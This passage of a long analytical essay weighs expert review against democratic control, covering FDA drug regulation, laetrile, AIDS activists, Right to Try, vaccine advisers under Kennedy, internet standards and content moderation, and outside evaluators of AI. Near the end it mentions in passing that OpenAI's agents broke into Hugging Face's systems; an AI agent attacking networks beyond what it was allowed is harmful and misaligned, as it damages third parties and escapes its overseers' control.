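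Kelsey's decision on thalidomide is a strong argument for giving an unelected specialist a veto. But she blocked the drug under the 1938 law, so the disaster was a poor argument for requiring proof of effectiveness as well. A better argument came from the FDA's review of drugs from before 1962, which by 1984 had covered about 3,400 products and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman, however, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962. Still, patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than those poisoned by a bad one, and officials get blamed mostly for deaths from bad drugs.

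### Laetrile

Laetrile is a version of amygdalin, a chemical in apricot kernels. Its promoter Ernst Krebs Jr. called it vitamin B-17, though it isn't a vitamin. By 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it for cancer. The Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy accused the FDA, drug companies and cancer specialists of suppressing a cheap cure. Alaska legalised laetrile in 1976, and more than 20 states followed. According to *Is Laetrile (Amygdalin or Vitamin B17) an Effective Alternative Cure for Cancer?*, an article on a nutrition website, The New York Times argued that people should be able to choose their own placebo.

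The state laws had an elected mandate, which METR lacks, but they couldn't make the drug effective, and federal law still banned shipping it across state lines. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FDA's rules protect dying patients too. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a drug is unsafe for anyone if it has no benefit to offset its dangers, and he listed earlier cancer "cures" containing turpentine, mustard and eggs.

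Specialists did look into laetrile. The government's National Cancer Institute asked doctors for cases in which it had helped, and an expert panel evaluated 67 of them. Two patients' tumours had disappeared and four had shrunk. Six cases among 70,000 patients was weak evidence, and misdiagnosis or other treatment could explain them, but the institute still paid for trials. In a preliminary trial with six patients, two who ate raw almonds developed symptoms of cyanide poisoning, because an enzyme in almonds releases cyanide from amygdalin.

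Moertel, Fleming and colleagues then treated 178 patients at four cancer centres, and reported the results in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (1982). No standard treatment could help these patients further, but most were in good general condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy. They received injections for three weeks and then tablets, along with the diet, vitamins and enzymes that laetrile's promoters recommended. The cancer shrank temporarily in one of the 175 patients whose tumours the doctors could assess. It had grown in more than half of the patients by the end of the injections, and in all of them seven months later. Half died within about five months of starting treatment. Several had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood levels close to lethal.

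The trial had no comparison group, so Moertel's team couldn't have detected a slight slowing of the cancer. According to CAM-Cancer, a database on alternative treatments, nobody has ever run a randomised trial of laetrile. But advanced tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so Moertel's result is strong evidence that laetrile doesn't shrink them. If it had shrunk tumours in even 3% of patients, the chance of seeing one success or none in 175 would have been about 3%. The promoters said the doctors had tested the wrong substance.

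### AIDS activists and the trials

By the autumn of 1988, AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the FDA had approved only one drug against the virus, AZT. On 11 October, more than 1,000 people from ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and its allies surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175. The protesters wanted faster approval and an end to trials that gave dying people a placebo. They had in mind the trial that led to AZT's approval, in which 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug.

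Later that month the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after phase II. George Bush, then vice-president, had been pressing for something similar as part of a deregulation drive, so the protest was not the only cause.

The sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how the activists then taught themselves the subject. Iris Long, a chemist, tutored ACT UP members, and one of them, Mark Harrington, began by compiling a glossary of the words he didn't know. The activists then objected to how researchers ran drug trials. Researchers liked to exclude patients who took other medicines, because that made one drug's effect easier to see. The activists answered that real patients took several drugs at once and that strict rules pushed desperate people into lying about it. Some patients had already paid chemists to check whether their capsules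 contained the real drug, or shared pills so that everyone would get some of it. Secret cheating makes a trial's results less reliable, and a number of statisticians agreed that looser rules would produce better science.

They had some evidence for this. In 1989 the FDA approved inhaled pentamidine, which prevents a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS, based partly on trials run by community doctors. After a large protest at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, the federal network that ran AIDS trials opened its meetings and gave patients' representatives seats on its committees.

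The activists also won a "parallel track", which let patients who couldn't join a trial get the drug while the trial went on. It began in 1989 with the drug ddI. Recruitment to the ddI trials was slow at first, and some researchers blamed the parallel track, since few people will accept a random choice of treatment if they can ask for the new one. Activists blamed the design of the trials, and both explanations are plausible.

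Some of the activists later wanted stricter trials. In 1993 researchers on Concorde, a large European trial, reported that giving people AZT before they had symptoms did not help them live longer. The FDA had meanwhile approved ddI and another drug on the basis of changes in blood counts, and nobody knew how much good they did. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had founded after leaving ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, and calling for a trial with thousands of patients.

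The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. Combinations of protease inhibitors and older drugs helped cut American AIDS deaths by almost half in 1997, so the people who wanted faster approval turned out to be right about protease inhibitors. But Harrington's group had good reason to doubt saquinavir itself, because the body absorbed its first version poorly.

Epstein also acknowledges that the activists who mastered the science, mostly educated white men, became a small elite inside their own movement. Some other members came to distrust these activists' meetings with government scientists and in 1991 proposed halting the meetings for six months.

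### Right to Try

The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, led the Right to Try campaign to let dying patients take drugs that had passed only phase I trials, without asking the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018), 40 states passed such laws in five years, and the institute aimed to remove the government from an individual's choice. President Trump signed a federal version in May 2018. It covers people with a life-threatening illness who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a clinical trial.

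The FDA already had a scheme called expanded access, under which it granted nearly all requests. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the agency granted 7,110 of 7,176 single-patient requests between 2010 and 2015, and 17,806 of 17,964 between 2019 and 2023, or 99% in both periods. The agency usually handled emergency requests by phone, and others took a median of four days.

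| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's permission | Needed | Not needed |
| Company's agreement | Needed | Needed |
| Recorded use | 17,806 single-patient requests granted, 2019 to 2023 | 21 drugs, May 2018 to December 2024 |
| Share of 238 community cancer doctors who had tried to use it | 46% | 14% |

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 21 drugs, 12 up to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Nobody publishes the number of patients. Trump has said that the Right to Try law saved thousands and thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this.

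The 99% figure makes the FDA look slightly better than it should, because it leaves out patients whose doctors were put off by the forms and those whose requests were refused by the drug company. But most refusals come from drug companies, and Right to Try doesn't help with those because it doesn't oblige a company to supply anything. Large companies generally prefer to keep the FDA involved, since they want its approval later and it knows about side effects in confidential trials elsewhere. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the law, now says that it failed, although he credits it with making expanded access better known and simplifying the application form, which takes about 45 minutes.

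### What the campaigns asked for

These campaigns can't be told apart by how sincere their supporters were. People took laetrile because they wanted to live. Matthew Bellina, a former navy pilot with the paralysing disease ALS, gave his name to the federal Right to Try Act. He later received NurOwn, an experimental cell treatment, under the act and believed it helped him. Then the maker reported a randomised trial in which about 33% of treated patients met the target for slower decline, against 28% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. NurOwn may have helped Bellina, but neither he nor his doctor could have known.

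In 1977 a federal court convicted several leaders of the laetrile committee of conspiring to smuggle the drug. But companies also made money from faster approval of AIDS drugs, so profit doesn't distinguish the laetrile campaign from the AIDS campaign either.

These groups differed in what they demanded. Laetrile's supporters and the Goldwater Institute asked for a way around the FDA's judgment, while the AIDS activists ended up asking for a share in it. Having a share meant facing the results, and some of the activists changed their position when AZT disappointed them, which Laetrile's promoters never had to do. The Right to Try Act also limits how the FDA can use the outcomes of patients who take drugs under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, so later patients benefit less from those outcomes than they could.

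This contrast is slightly too favourable to the AIDS activists. In 1988 many of them wanted access to drugs before there was good evidence about them. Buyers' clubs imported unapproved medicines, and in 1989 the activist group Project Inform ran an unauthorised trial of Compound Q, an extract of Chinese cucumber root, in which some patients died. The activists also had circumstances in their favour, because companies had promising AIDS drugs and researchers needed patients who trusted them. The evidence showed that laetrile didn't work, so a patient who studied it as closely as Harrington studied the evidence on AIDS drugs would have stopped taking laetrile.

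### A dying patient's claim

Abigail Burroughs was a 21-year-old student with cancer of the head and neck whose doctor thought an experimental drug might help. She didn't qualify for the trials and died in 2001. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA for a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed phase I. The argument from personal choice behind the case is the strongest one anybody has made against expert review of medicines:

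1. A competent adult may decide what risks to take with her own body.
2. A dying patient with no approved treatment left has little to lose and perhaps a lot to gain.
3. If she knows the risks and accepts them, nobody else is in danger.
4. So officials who stop her for her own good are putting their judgment of what her last months are worth in place of hers.

The last point is sound, because it is step 3 of the anti-elitist argument applied to a patient's own life.

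In May 2006 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with the Alliance by two votes to one. The full court reversed the decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). According to the FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007), the majority found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Judge Thomas Griffith's opinion left the balance of risk and benefit to Congress and the FDA. Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, found it startling that the Constitution protects a right to marry but no right to try to save one's own life. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

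The decision settled who may strike the balance but didn't answer the moral argument, whose weak spot is the word "knows" in the third premise. Suppose a patient has six months to live, and a drug has a 5% chance of working and a 5% chance of killing her at once. The risk of death takes nine days off her life on average. If success means five more years, the chance of success adds three months on average, and the drug is a sensible gamble. If success means two more months, which is about what the typical new drug for solid tumours added in the 2000s, it adds only three days, and the drug is a bad gamble. After phase I nobody can tell her which gamble she is taking. A phase III trial would show which it is, but if every patient could buy the drug, few would volunteer for a trial that might give them the placebo. Patients who buy the drug early can therefore deprive later patients of the information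 they need to choose.

That supports a scheme like expanded access, with a quick check and the results reported to the FDA, but it gives little reason to refuse a patient who understands all this and still wants the drug.

### When strangers carry the risk

Some uses of AI resemble Abigail Burroughs's case. If a man asks a chatbot which of his own pills to stop taking, or a dying woman lets an experimental system choose her treatment, they bear most of the risk themselves. A reviewer who wants to forbid such uses has to explain why a clear warning isn't enough.

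The argument doesn't apply to the dangers that most AI safety reviews focus on, because those fall on bystanders who never agreed to them. The third premise is therefore false, and the argument fails. The laetrile dispute included a similar case. Chad Green, a three-year-old with leukaemia, was responding to chemotherapy when his parents stopped it and then took him to Mexico for laetrile. He died there in October 1979. His parents were as sincere as any patient in this history, but they were risking their son's life rather than their own.

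A critic can object that everyone puts strangers at risk all the time, and that nobody could drive if each driver needed the consent of every pedestrian. This is true, so societies get consent collectively. A legislature sets speed limits and licences drivers on everyone's behalf, and pedestrians who think the limits are too high can vote for somebody else. Taking bystanders' consent seriously therefore leads back to step 4 of the anti-elitist argument, the demand for public authorisation.

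A better objection is that holding a model back can also hurt people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from research it could have sped up, just as people have died while a good drug waited for approval. Reviewers should count these people, and how much weight to give them is a value judgment of the kind testers already have to make because of inductive risk. Still, it seems worse to expose a stranger to a danger than to delay offering him a benefit. Even Right to Try, the most permissive of these laws, does not require a company to provide its drug to a patient.

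### Experts under Kennedy

Under the second Trump administration, the complaint about medical experts came from the officials in charge of them. In 2025 the FDA began publishing its drug rejection letters, which lets outsiders check its reasons. It also limited new COVID-19 vaccines to older people and those at higher risk, and asked for new trials in healthy younger adults. Meanwhile, it offered reviews in a month or two to companies whose products senior officials considered a national priority. Requiring more evidence for one product and reviewing another faster can both be reasonable, but letting officials choose which products get faster reviews gives them a lot of room for favours.

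The larger change was in vaccine advice. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who recommend vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). His department justified the removals by saying that the committee was a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" and that the previous administration had appointed 13 of its members in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025).

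The second reason is fair under the chain of control that Chief Justice Roberts described, since an elected president's team could not change its advisers. The charge about industry money was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of members declaring conflicts of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

Kennedy went further in an interview with Tucker Carlson, which Boyd (2025) quotes in *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?*. He said people need to stop trusting the experts, because trusting them is "a feature of religion, and it's a feature of totalitarianism", and that citizens have an obligation to do their own research. Boyd, a philosopher, replies that anyone who researches a vaccine still depends on other people's work, so they still have to choose whom to trust. Kennedy's own plans support Boyd's point. In the same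 interview Kennedy said he wanted a bigger role for AI in judging vaccine safety, but a parent who can't check a virologist's reasoning can't check a model's either. He then appointed new advisers, whom parents would also have to trust.

In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new schedule, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Murphy called Kennedy's choices for the committee "distinctly unqualified" and held that Kennedy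 had broken the law requiring such committees to be balanced. Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* quotes Murphy describing an "abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise" of the committee.

The government then made an anti-elitist complaint about the judge. Department of Justice lawyers protested in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one man had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They had a point about the effect, as the committee didn't meet between the ruling and the appeal hearing on 6 October. The appeal judges also questioned Murphy's justification for blocking the members. But Congress wrote the law on balanced committees, so Murphy was enforcing an elected body's terms against an appointed minister. The government did not appeal against the rest of his order.

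The fall in hepatitis B vaccination at birth is hard to attribute to Kennedy. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, discusses her team's study of 1.3 million American babies. The share vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026, but the decline began in July 2023, long before the vote. She blames confusion, misinformation and official sources that contradict one another.

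Official advice can still matter a great deal. The review *Hepatitis B Virus* reports that in 1999, when American authorities recommended delaying the birth dose for babies whose mothers had tested negative, coverage among babies whose mothers had never been tested fell from 53% to 7%. Doctors had applied the new advice to the wrong babies. Chatlani (2026), in *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*, reports that coverage among babies of mothers who tested positive also fell, from about 98% in 2025 to about 94% in 2026. The share of those babies going without the dose roughly tripled, although the advice for them had not changed.

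The United States also lost its status as a country free of measles in November 2026, after more than 8,000 cases in two years. This can't be attributed to the new committee, because the big Texas outbreak began in January 2025, before Kennedy took office, and no study has measured how much his statements added. The cases do show that babies are among those harmed when vaccination falls. Maxmen (2026), in *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say*, counts 13 deaths, including a seven-month-old in New York and infants in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Babies usually don't get the measles vaccine before their first birthday, so their safety depends on what other people choose.

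## Internet regulation and unelected judges of speech

In the 1990s, some of the people who had built the internet, or had moved much of their lives onto it, wanted governments to leave the whole network alone because they thought its users could govern themselves. This was a bigger demand than the one made by patients seeking unapproved drugs, who asked the government to stay out of decisions about their own bodies.

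### Kings, presidents and voting

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards. In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, proposed that the internet adopt an addressing system from a rival set of standards that many governments preferred. The IETF's rank-and-file engineers were furious. At their July meeting, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told them, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." According to *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, the phrase captured the engineers' political values as well as their technical ones. Soon after this revolt against their leaders, the board lost its final say over standards, and the engineers set up a lottery among regular participants to pick the committee that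 appoints the leadership.

The IETF's objection to voting is harder to reconcile with democracy. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the reasoning. The chair of a working group asks the people on each side to hum, and uses the noise to find out where the disagreement lies. The group then has to address the objections, however few people hold them. Five engineers who have found a flaw can therefore hold up a hundred, and newcomers who turn up to back their employer's proposal shouldn't be able to push it through by numbers. Resnick wrote the memo because groups had slipped from this practice and were often letting the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

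This was a mild form of elite rule. *Internet Policy Formation*, a 2002 talk at the World Wide Web Consortium, described consensus as "mediated by Elders", the engineers who had built the internet that everyone else used. A 1990s description preserved by Elon University quotes a participant who suggested that anyone who couldn't write well should try one of the many standards groups in Europe. But anyone with a good argument could join, and use of the resulting standards was voluntary.

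The engineers still made choices for other people. In 2000 the IETF decided not to build wiretapping into its standards, six years after Congress had required American telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap. It had a good technical reason, which was that criminals could also use any access built for the police. But how much the police should be able to hear is a question of values, and an elected body had answered it differently for telephones.

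On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online liberties, argued that internet users had a right to govern themselves. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) told the world's governments that they needed the consent of the governed and had "neither solicited nor received ours".

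That is step 4 of the anti-elitist argument, but Barlow's covering note is much less democratic. He acknowledged that only five senators had voted against the law, and complained that the people who passed it knew nothing about the internet. He quoted a friend who compared this to letting "the illiterate" "tell you what to read". This is an argument for rule by people who know more, and Estlund's question about what makes them boss applies to it. Barlow also spoke for a small and fairly privileged population. About one American adult in seven had internet access in 1995, and he signed the declaration from Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets. In 1997 the Supreme Court, whose judges are unelected, gave Barlow most of what he wanted by striking down the indecency rules.

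### The fight over SOPA and PIPA

In 2011 the insiders making the rules were elected politicians and the industries that lobbied them. Two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have let the Justice Department get court orders against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Internet providers would have had to block those sites in the domain name system, which turns a website's name into its numerical address, and payment and advertising companies would have had to stop doing business with them. The bills had sponsors from both parties and the backing of the film and recording industries and the US Chamber of Commerce.

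On 15 December 2011, 83 engineers, including Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, wrote to Congress against the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. In their letter, reproduced in CircleID's *Over 80 Internet Inventors and Engineers Send Open Letter to US Congress* (2011), they warned that blocking sites would "inevitably cause network errors and security problems" while determined pirates got round it. One worry was that engineers were introducing a security system that let computers reject forged answers about a site's address, and a false answer ordered by a court would look just like a forgery.

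The founders of Google, Twitter and Yahoo had objected a day earlier, according to *Internet architects oppose US online piracy bills* (2011). The bills would have made search engines remove links, so the founders had money at stake as well as principles.

Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, mapped 9,757 online stories about the bills over 17 months and the links between them. For more than a year, a fairly small group of campaigners, law professors and technology sites kept the bills under discussion. Techdirt, a blog, attracted more links than any newspaper. One Reddit user started a boycott that made Go Daddy, which registers website names, drop its support for the bills the next day. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia closed its English edition for 24 hours after a debate among about 2,000 contributors. Thousands of other sites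 joined in, Google put a petition on its home page, and several million people phoned or emailed Congress.

The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 declared supporters and 31 opponents in Congress on the day of the blackout. A day later it counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. The total had risen from 111 to 166, so most of the new opponents had probably not taken a public position until they saw which side was popular. Congress shelved both bills.

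Some observers concluded that Google and Facebook had become a lobby as strong as Hollywood. Benkler and colleagues think the public won, though they admit that their method can't detect private meetings. They also point out that the subject suited people who spend much of their time online, and that blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Benkler had argued for years that the internet would widen public debate, so this was the result he hoped for. Still, company money alone can't easily explain the blackout, since Wikipedia is a charity and its volunteers made the decision.

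The engineers' technical objection had mostly succeeded before the blackout. A week earlier, Senator Patrick Leahy, PIPA's main sponsor, had offered to have the blocking provision studied before anyone used it. The public protest stopped the rest of the legislation, including the measures to cut off pirate sites' income, on which engineers had no special authority. Experts and the public both opposed the legislation, but for partly different reasons.

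Later experience partly supports the engineers' warning. British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites since 2011, and the network there still works. But in October 2024 Italy's system for blocking pirated football cut many users off from Google Drive for hours, the kind of collateral damage the 83 engineers predicted.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The president appoints the five members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2017, the FCC asked for public comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the state's investigators had found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

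Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and someone investigators couldn't identify submitted about 1.6 million more on the same side. Slightly more than half of the fake comments therefore supported the rules, although only the industry's campaign had a large budget.

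The industry group hired marketing firms to recruit real people by offering rewards. According to Law & Crime, a legal news site, these ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement" products. The firms instead copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data from a breach. One comment came in the name of a Long Island man who had been dead for seven years. Three firms paid $4.4 million in penalties. The attorney general, Letitia James, found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, so she didn't accuse them of breaking the law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* notes, however, that the organisers had ignored several red flags.

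The organisers wrote in their own documents that they wanted millions of letters to give Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The industry was paying to make the repeal look popular, although a few appointed officials would make the decision and Pai already had the votes. The commission repealed the rules by three to two in December 2017.

Real opinion seems to have run the other way. Ryan Singel of Stanford studied about 800,000 comments that didn't match any form letter and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal. People who write their own letters to a regulator aren't a representative sample of the country, so this is weaker evidence of public opinion than it appears. Officials replied that they weigh arguments and don't count letters. This is reasonable and roughly matches Resnick's view of humming, but it also means that the 8.5 million letters shouldn't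 have helped Pai justify the repeal, even if all of them had been real.

A campaign like this would be harder to catch now. Repeated wording gave away many of the 2017 fakes, but a language model can write eight million letters, each worded differently.

### Who may take down a post

The law that Barlow hated also made private companies the main judges of speech online. Its Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post and what the sites remove. The companies built "trust and safety" departments to police harmful posts and accounts. Most of this work is routine and widely supported, such as deleting spam and images of child abuse. The controversy is over the smaller part that involves politics or disputed facts.

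Facebook tried to answer the complaint that its executives had too much power by creating an Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 with about twenty members, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a former editor of The Guardian. The company pays for the board through a trust. The board can order Facebook to restore a post, but its advice on general rules isn't binding. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but objected that Facebook had set no end date. Eminent people whom no voter had chosen were ruling on whether a former president could address his followers, though the alternative was a ruling by Mark Zuckerberg alone, without published reasons.

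The US Department of Homeland Security announced its Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 without publishing a charter. The board was meant to coordinate the department's own work and had no power to remove content. Critics called it a Ministry of Truth. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

The critics' best evidence is about errors and pressure:

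- From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made, on the advice of health experts, and then stopped because the virus's origin was an open question.
- In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months to take down COVID posts, including humour and satire.
- Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, to remind him of his duties under EU law. The Commission said Breton hadn't cleared the letter with his colleagues.

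Two states and five social media users took the American complaint to court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. The justices did not decide whether the officials' pressure on the companies was lawful. A month earlier they had unanimously held, in a case about the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech.

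In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington led a project that looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media platforms. House Republicans subpoenaed the observatory, activists sued it, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. In June 2024 the university let the contracts of the observatory's leading researchers lapse and stopped its election work, though it denied that it was closing the observatory.

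The researchers replied that they had only reported posts, as any citizen may, and that the companies ignored most of the reports. By their own count, the platforms acted on about a third of the links and removed about one in eight. The 22 million tweets that some critics said the project had got censored were tweets the researchers collected afterwards to study. The reply is stronger on the numbers than on the government's role, because federal officials had helped set up channels for these reports, and a company may find it hard to ignore a suggestion when the agencies that regulate it know about it.

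Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and joined the board of the social network Bluesky in 2024, argues that only a government, or somebody acting for one, can censor protected speech, and that everyone else is choosing what to associate with. This is correct as American constitutional law, but it won't satisfy a user whose livelihood depends on a platform with three billion people. That user has a fair complaint about unaccountable power, though it is more about Mark Zuckerberg than about researchers at Stanford.

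In 2025 Zuckerberg dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States and copied a system from X. Users write corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This system is a better answer to the charge of elitism than only removing the experts would be, though most proposed corrections never appear and many arrive after a post has spread.

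The Trump administration also took the argument abroad, mainly against the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create, explain removals and let users appeal. The European Parliament passed the act in 2022 by 539 votes to 54, so it has a far better mandate than Facebook's board. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and refusing to give researchers data. The fine didn't require X to remove any opinion. Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from the United States. It had already announced that it would refuse visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Masnick reports that in July 2026 a federal court ruled against the visa policy because it punished people for their own speech and associations.

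### From posts to models

Some critics had connected speech rules with AI rules well before the campaign against METR. In 2023, Lewis's *The public has been shut out of the AI debate* blamed a "technocratic elite" for both. His example of an unelected official was Breton, who had told Silicon Valley "I am the enforcer". Breton was a good target, but the Commission was not acting without democratic control, since the European Parliament went on to pass the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. Lewis wanted more attention to mistakes in facial recognition and to software that detects tumours that aren't there, but finding those mistakes would take technical skill.

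David Sacks made the comparison in a post on X on 18 September 2026, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026). He wrote that the plan was to put "unfireable EA minders" (people from effective altruism) inside every AI company, and that they would run to the press whenever they didn't get their way. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, as *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains. Under product liability, judges and juries would decide after the harm had occurred, and they would need expert witnesses to explain what the model had done.

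Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online published the fullest version. Its founder, Mike Benz, worked at the State Department during Trump's first term and has campaigned for years against what he calls the "censorship industry". The foundation claimed that "regulatory migrants" were moving from counter-disinformation into AI safety, and its main example was Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 Ovadya had sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Trump or restoring his account. For instance, Facebook could delay Trump's posts for seven days or have experts review them. People who wanted to see a post that broke the rules might first have to watch a lesson and answer questions about it.

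A quiz before reading a politician's words is patronising, and the foundation is right to dislike it. But Trump was under a complete ban at the time, so most of Ovadya's options would have let more of his words through. The foundation also objected that Ovadya had advised OpenAI on Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set the rules for AI. That makes him an odd example of an expert who wants to keep the public out.

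The rest of the case depends mostly on association. Ovadya was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that tracked accounts it linked to Russian influence. The dashboard deserves its bad reputation, since Twitter's staff had concluded privately that many of these accounts belonged to ordinary Americans, but the foundation doesn't show that Ovadya was involved in it. The foundation's case against METR relied on the politics of METR's chief executive and METR's work with RAND, neither of which involves policing speech.

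There is better evidence that content moderation and AI safety overlap as professions, especially inside companies. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules on what people could post, became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in 2022. In July 2026, at TrustCon, a conference for moderators, Masnick and his guests discussed the break-in at Hugging Face in the same session as social media bans for children.

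Disinformation researchers and AI evaluators also disagree with each other. The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman has studied how to slow viral misinformation and worked at the University of Washington centre that was Stanford's partner in 2020. In November 2026 he attacked the evaluators' independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which traces the board members and donors that many of them share and dismisses the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks. His criticism is evidence against the idea that the two groups form a single class with a single agenda.

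### Testing the comparison

The foundation's most serious point is that people who define "safe" AI gain influence over what the systems say and who can use them. How worrying this is depends on what those people test.

| What the reviewer tests | How harm would happen | How far the result depends on the reviewer's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent can break into a computer network | Directly, through machines | Very little |
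| Whether a model gives usable steps for making a pathogen | Through what the user does with them | Somewhat, in borderline answers |
| Whether a model can talk people into false beliefs | Through what readers believe | A good deal |
| Whether a model treats political subjects fairly | Through what readers believe | Almost entirely |

A false post about vaccines does harm only if people believe it, and others can reply to it, but an agent can break into a hospital's network without persuading anyone. The network's logs record whether it got in, and Republican and Democratic testers should read them the same way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and that fact doesn't depend on anyone's views about free speech. Political bias could still influence which tests a reviewer runs, but it is hard to see what a partisan would gain from hiding or inventing a break-in.

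The comparison is much closer for rules about what AI assistants may say. More than a billion people use assistants, and one-sided answers are harder to notice than deleted posts because users can't see what was left out. Google gave critics an example in February 2024, when its Gemini model drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms and the company had to stop it from making pictures of people. Google's staff had introduced one kind of bias while trying to avoid another, and outside evaluators weren't involved.

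The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, has also started to examine AI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* studied how AI models handle political expression. Models that advised users not to protest against restrictive governments often cited the legal and personal risks. The board thought there was a real danger that models would reinforce these governments' censorship. This is a case of speech moderators reviewing AI, as the foundation feared, but the board was worried that models would allow too little speech.

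Governments have been more willing to judge what chatbots say, and they include officials who object to unelected judges of speech. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so its security assessment of a model is partly a judgment on opinions. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, so an official has to decide which models qualify. The same month the attorney general of Missouri, the state that had brought the *Murthy* case, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

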